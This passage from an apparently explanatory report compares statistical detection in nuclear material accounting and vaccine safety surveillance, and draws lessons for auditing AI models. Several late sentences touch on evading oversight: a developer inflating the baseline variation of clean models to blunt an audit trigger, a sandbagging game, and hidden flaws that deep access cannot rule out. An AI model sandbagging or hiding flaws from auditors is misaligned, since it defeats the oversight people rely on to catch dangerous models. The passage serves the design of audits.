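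Avenhaus and Nakicenovic apply this to a reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York. Over six months, errors in measuring the incoming fuel and the outgoing product account for about 90% of the variance, and σ is 4.126 kg of plutonium. By the formula, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a diversion of 10 kg about 78% of the time. A diversion would have to be about 13.6 kg to be detected 95% of the time.

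An operator could also falsify the records so that the books balance. The inspectors therefore measure a random sample of the operator's batches themselves and test whether the two sets of figures differ. Each test can raise a false alarm, so Avenhaus and Nakicenovic divide one agreed false-alarm rate α between them:

1 − α = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂).

If the overall false-alarm rate α is 5% and the two tests have the same false-alarm rate, that rate is 2.53% each. The formula assumes the tests are independent. They are negatively correlated because both use the operator's data, but this makes almost no difference here.

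The stricter threshold lowers the material-balance test's chance of detecting the 10 kg diversion from 78% to 68%. In return, the inspectors can also catch falsified records. Since an operator could mix the two methods, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic judge the system by how well it detects the mix that is hardest to find. They keep the tests separate so that when one raises an alarm, inspectors immediately know roughly where the problem lies.

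### Goals that large plants cannot meet

In 1977, an advisory group proposed numerical detection goals for the IAEA. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, notes that the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines and not as requirements. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, lists the main ones:

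| Material | Amount to detect | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same amounts | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of nuclear material as roughly what a country might need for one bomb. Under its guidelines, the agency aims for a detection probability of 90% to 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The time limits for detection can be longer in countries where the agency has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

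Cochran considers the goals too lenient. A country that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, well within the one-month limit. Cochran also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large.

Large plants have trouble meeting even the existing goals, because σ grows with the amount of plutonium they process while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1995) calculated σ for plants of different sizes. The last column below applies the detection formula to those figures, with a 5% false alarm rate.

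| Spent fuel per year | Measurement error | σ over a year | Diversion detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes | 1% | 2.4 kg | 7.9 kg | 95% |
| 100 tonnes | 1% | 8 kg | 26 kg | 26% |
| 800 tonnes | 1% | 64 kg | 211 kg | 6% |
| 800 tonnes | 0.2% | 12.8 kg | 42 kg | 15% |

At the largest plant, the test would raise an alarm 6% of the time if 8 kg were missing and 5% of the time if nothing were. If such a diversion occurred in one of every 1,000 yearly balances, an alarm would raise the probability of a diversion from 0.10% to only 0.13%.

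Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known version of this criticism in 1990. Lyman reports that Miller estimated the smallest detectable diversion at 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, for Japan's planned 800-tonne Rokkasho plant. Miller's estimate is higher than the 211 kg in the table because it implies about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year instead of 6.4.

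Through the mid-1980s, the IAEA's accounting goal was 8 kg or 3.3% of the plant's yearly plutonium, whichever was larger. For a large plant, that meant setting the goal at whatever the measurements could detect, which in effect conceded that they could not detect a loss of 8 kg. The agency's 1991 criteria no longer mention this goal, and Lyman suspects that dropping it also concealed how poorly the accounting performed.

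Lyman would accept more false alarms to improve detection. This would help at a plant like the one near Buffalo, where raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% would raise the chance of detecting 8 kg in six months from 62% to 74%. It would not help much at an 800-tonne plant with 1% errors, where inspectors would have to raise an alarm on 94% of balances with no diversion to detect 8 kg 95% of the time. Only better measurements or other kinds of evidence could solve that problem.

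### The replies

IAEA officials said large plants could be safeguarded, partly by drawing up the accounts more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator estimates the plutonium inside the plant weekly or even daily. Less material passes through in each period, so σ is smaller.

How much this helps depends on how fast the material disappears. Suppose an operator takes 10 kg from the plant near Buffalo over a year, and the inspectors allow a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole year. If errors in the two half-years are independent, the detection probabilities are:

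| How the operator takes the 10 kg | One balance a year | Two balances a year |
|---|---|---|
| All in one half-year | 53% | 69% |
| 5 kg in each half-year | 53% | 41% |

Balancing the material accounts more often makes a sudden diversion easier to detect and a slow one harder. Burr, Bonner and colleagues make the same point in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, but they still consider frequent accounting valuable because it makes slow diversions only slightly harder to detect. Inspectors can also run a test for slow losses alongside one for sudden losses, if they set both thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate within the limit.

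The Office of Technology Assessment cites one study estimating that near-real-time accountancy at large plants could detect sudden diversions down to about 17 kg and slow ones down to about 24 kg. Those limits are far better than 211 kg, but they still amount to two or three significant quantities. Burr and colleagues, one of whom works at the IAEA, still say that large plants typically cannot achieve a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg over a year.

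Another reply is that inspectors do not rely on the accounts alone. CNIC's critical paper *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* reports the Japanese government's argument that cameras and seals also protect the material. Anyone diverting plutonium would also have to get it out of the building. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that taking 8 kg from the first stage of the process would require removing about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive solution, but near the end of the process 30 to 40 litres would be enough. More than 1,000 pipes and other lines can pass through the shielding of a large plant.

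*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how the IAEA prepared for Rokkasho. More than 50 experts met between 1988 and 1992 and recommended frequent accounting, automatic monitoring of the process and an on-site laboratory. The agency later identified just under 100 tanks and other vessels that mattered for safeguards and took part in calibrating them.

The critics' arithmetic is correct, but it applies to only one of the safeguards. It is hard to say whether the whole system meets the 95% goal, because Burr and colleagues consider the detection probability of measures such as smart cameras difficult to quantify. Lyman notes having seen no report on Rokkasho's safeguards that claimed the plant could meet the detection goals.

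### What happened after nuclear alarms

Lyman describes several real discrepancies, including one at a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, where the unaccounted-for material had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed it was powder stuck inside the equipment. Instruments could measure this powder only to within about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the measurements could not rule out that 8 kg was missing.

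The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly, but the operator resisted. After a campaign group publicized the discrepancy in 1994, the operator agreed to shut the factory down. It spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for, which was still not clearly below a significant quantity.

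The explanation was less complete at the nearby reprocessing plant. In January 2003, Japan reported that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than calculations for the incoming fuel predicted. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg of the difference to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel casing, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could know these figures so precisely, given the difficulty of measuring plutonium in waste.

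Material accounting at the Thorp plant in Britain detected a real loss, caused by a leak rather than a diversion. A broken pipe released about 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's safeguards staff noticed the discrepancy about eight months after the leak began, and the operator confirmed the leak a month later. Lyman notes that the operator had described its near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational". The alarm was useful, but 190 kg of diverted plutonium could have supplied more than 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

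None of these cases ended in a finding of diversion. They are too few, and too unlike ordinary yearly balances, to support an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

### The maximised test for vaccines

The Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with several health maintenance organisations. Since 2005, its researchers have used rapid cycle analysis, in which they repeatedly check new health records for illnesses that occur more often than expected after vaccination. A result above the threshold is a signal, which should lead to a more careful study.

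The researchers first used Wald's sequential test, which requires them to choose in advance how much the vaccine might raise the risk. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, a poor choice could delay a signal or cause the test to miss it. The Datalink therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best.

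Suppose past records predict μ cases of an illness among the people vaccinated so far, and the researchers observe c cases. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, the likelihood ratio under a Poisson model, a standard model for counts of rare events, is

Λ(R) = Rᶜ · e^(−(R−1)μ).

This is largest when R = c/μ. The maximised test uses that value, so when c is greater than μ its score is

ln Λ = μ − c + c · ln(c/μ).

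When c is no greater than μ, the score is zero, because the test looks only for increases in risk.

If ten cases are observed where past records predicted four, Wald's test with R = 2 gives a likelihood ratio of about 19 in favour of a vaccine risk. With R = 10, the ratio is about two in a million, so researchers looking for a tenfold risk would conclude that the vaccine was safe. The maximised test uses R = 2.5 and gives a ratio of about 24.

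Choosing R after seeing the data makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. The score is therefore not an e-process, and if testing of a safe vaccine continued forever, it would eventually cross any fixed threshold. Researchers have to set a maximum length for the surveillance and calculate a threshold that keeps the total false-alarm rate within the limit. AI auditors who do not know how often flawed models fail could use the same test on an unchanging model, but they would also have to set a maximum length and calculate the threshold for it.

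*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the test on drugs with known risks, similar in purpose to an experiment with planted flaws. Brown and colleagues used six years of records from about eight million people. The test detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for either of two control drugs. With so few drugs, these results are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 34% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

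### What became of the vaccine signals

Gandhi and colleagues reviewed 18 vaccine studies published between 2018 and mid-2024, half of which used the Datalink. Twelve only looked for signals, and six also followed up with a stronger study design. Most of these studies therefore provide no evidence about how many signals are confirmed on follow-up, which is the figure that would be most useful to an audit programme.

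The review does describe how individual concerns turned out. In one of its early successes, the Datalink found a signal that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox increased the risk of seizures in young children. The finding led doctors to give the chickenpox vaccine separately. In another early case, a national reporting system received more reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a meningitis vaccine was introduced. The Datalink found no association, which supported continued vaccination.

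A more recent signal came early in the use of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, when rapid cycle analysis indicated a fivefold increase in the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome. The increase did not persist as surveillance continued. At the end of the surveillance period, researchers also compared vaccinated people with similar people who had attended a routine check-up, using a method that adjusts for more differences between the groups.

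Gandhi and colleagues cite this signal as an example of how early data can mislead. The first people to get a new vaccine tend to have a higher risk of illness than later recipients, and publicity about a possible side effect can lead to more reports of it. The later data count against a fivefold risk but do not rule out a much smaller one, because the syndrome is so rare that rapid cycle analysis has little power to detect a small increase.

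Alarms need follow-up mainly because the first test makes only a rough comparison. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of US children, tested 15 health outcomes every month against rates from earlier years, a method it calls rapid screening. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends a large, well-designed cohort study after such screening, because the early data are usually too sparse to adjust for other causes of illness.

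### Knowing what a clean result looks like

A false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the estimate of how clean cases behave. Nuclear inspectors can calculate σ from the errors of individual measurements, but those errors have often been poorly known. Ehinger and Johnson call the lack of reliable error estimates a major problem at the Tokai reprocessing plant. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, such gaps meant inspectors rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator's figures.

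Burr and colleagues show that when inspectors compare their own measurements with the operator's, a threshold based on few past measurements can produce more false alarms than intended. In one example, the inspectors estimate the normal variation from three earlier inspections with ten pairs of measurements each. If they set the threshold at 1.65 estimated standard deviations, there is only a 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 5% or less. To be 99% sure that it is, they would need a threshold of 2.94. Even if their estimate were exactly right, the higher threshold would raise the smallest discrepancy they could detect 95% of the time from 3.3 to 4.6 standard deviations.

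Near-real-time accountancy also needs a baseline from a period when nobody is diverting material. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that an operator could add and remove material at random during this period, which would make the normal variation look larger and later losses harder to detect. The IAEA planned to compare each plant with similar ones, but there are few large plants and most have unique designs. A developer could likewise inflate the variation in the supposedly clean models that AI auditors use to calibrate a trigger.

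Vaccine researchers have far more data, but background rates can change. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the Datalink's methods that compared two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, which contradicted earlier studies. The researchers traced this result to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, which probably arose because the health organisations had become better at collecting data.

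Records can also change after researchers have tested them. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests usually assume earlier data stay the same. Gandhi and colleagues report that some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks for records to become more complete.

AI auditors have some advantages. They can save every answer, so the data do not change, and they can test a clean model as often as they like. But the grader can change, and new models may differ from the clean ones used to set the threshold. Nuclear inspectors have seen a similar effect at Tokai, where Ehinger and Johnson report that the difference between expected and measured plutonium had a consistent bias for each type of reactor that supplied the fuel.

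### Base rates

Vaccine researchers usually know roughly how common an illness is without the vaccine. They can use this background rate to calculate how many cases to expect, but not to estimate what share of the possible side effects they test for are real. They could estimate that share if every study published its signals and the results of follow-up, including the signals that disappeared.

Nuclear inspectors have even less information. They do not know what share of material balances conceal a diversion. If they investigate a set of alarms and confirm no diversions, they still learn little about diversions that raised no alarm.

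AI auditors are in much the same position as the nuclear inspectors, but a programme that screens 1,000 models a year would collect evidence much faster than inspectors with a handful of large plants. If it also used deep access to investigate a random sample of the models that passed the routine tests, it could begin to estimate how common flawed models are and how many the routine tests miss. But if 1% of the models that passed were flawed, 100 such investigations would still have about a 37% chance of finding no flawed models.

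### Whether follow-up can settle the question

Vaccine signals are the easiest of the three to check. Researchers can read patients' charts to confirm the diagnoses, choose a better comparison group and wait for more people to get the vaccine. Each signal also concerns a particular vaccine and illness, so they know what to test. For a very rare illness, though, they may have to wait a long time or accept that they can't rule out a small risk.

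Nuclear inspectors sometimes find the missing material, as they did at the Tokai fuel factory, but the operator may have to stop production and take equipment apart. If the plutonium has gone into waste that nobody measured properly, inspectors may no longer be able to recover an exact figure. Earlier records can help explain discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors at a small German reprocessing plant copied readings from 25 tanks and later used them to resolve several discrepancies.

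Unlike nuclear inspectors and vaccine safety monitors, AI auditors can repeat a suspicious test on an identical copy of the model with fresh prompts, so they can easily confirm a failure that happens fairly often. Showing that a model has no hidden flaw is much harder. In the sandbagging game, the investigators accused every clean model even after examining activations. Deep access can therefore leave a suspicion that nobody can confirm or dismiss, as happened in the dispute at Tokai.

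The inspectors at Tokai had no quick way to force a decision, and the dispute continued until outsiders publicised it. AI auditors could avoid this by agreeing with developers beforehand on a deadline and on what happens if the investigation is still inconclusive by then. If the suspected flaw is serious, the model might stay under restrictions until the developer provides the missing evidence. If it is mild, the auditors might release the model and test it more often.
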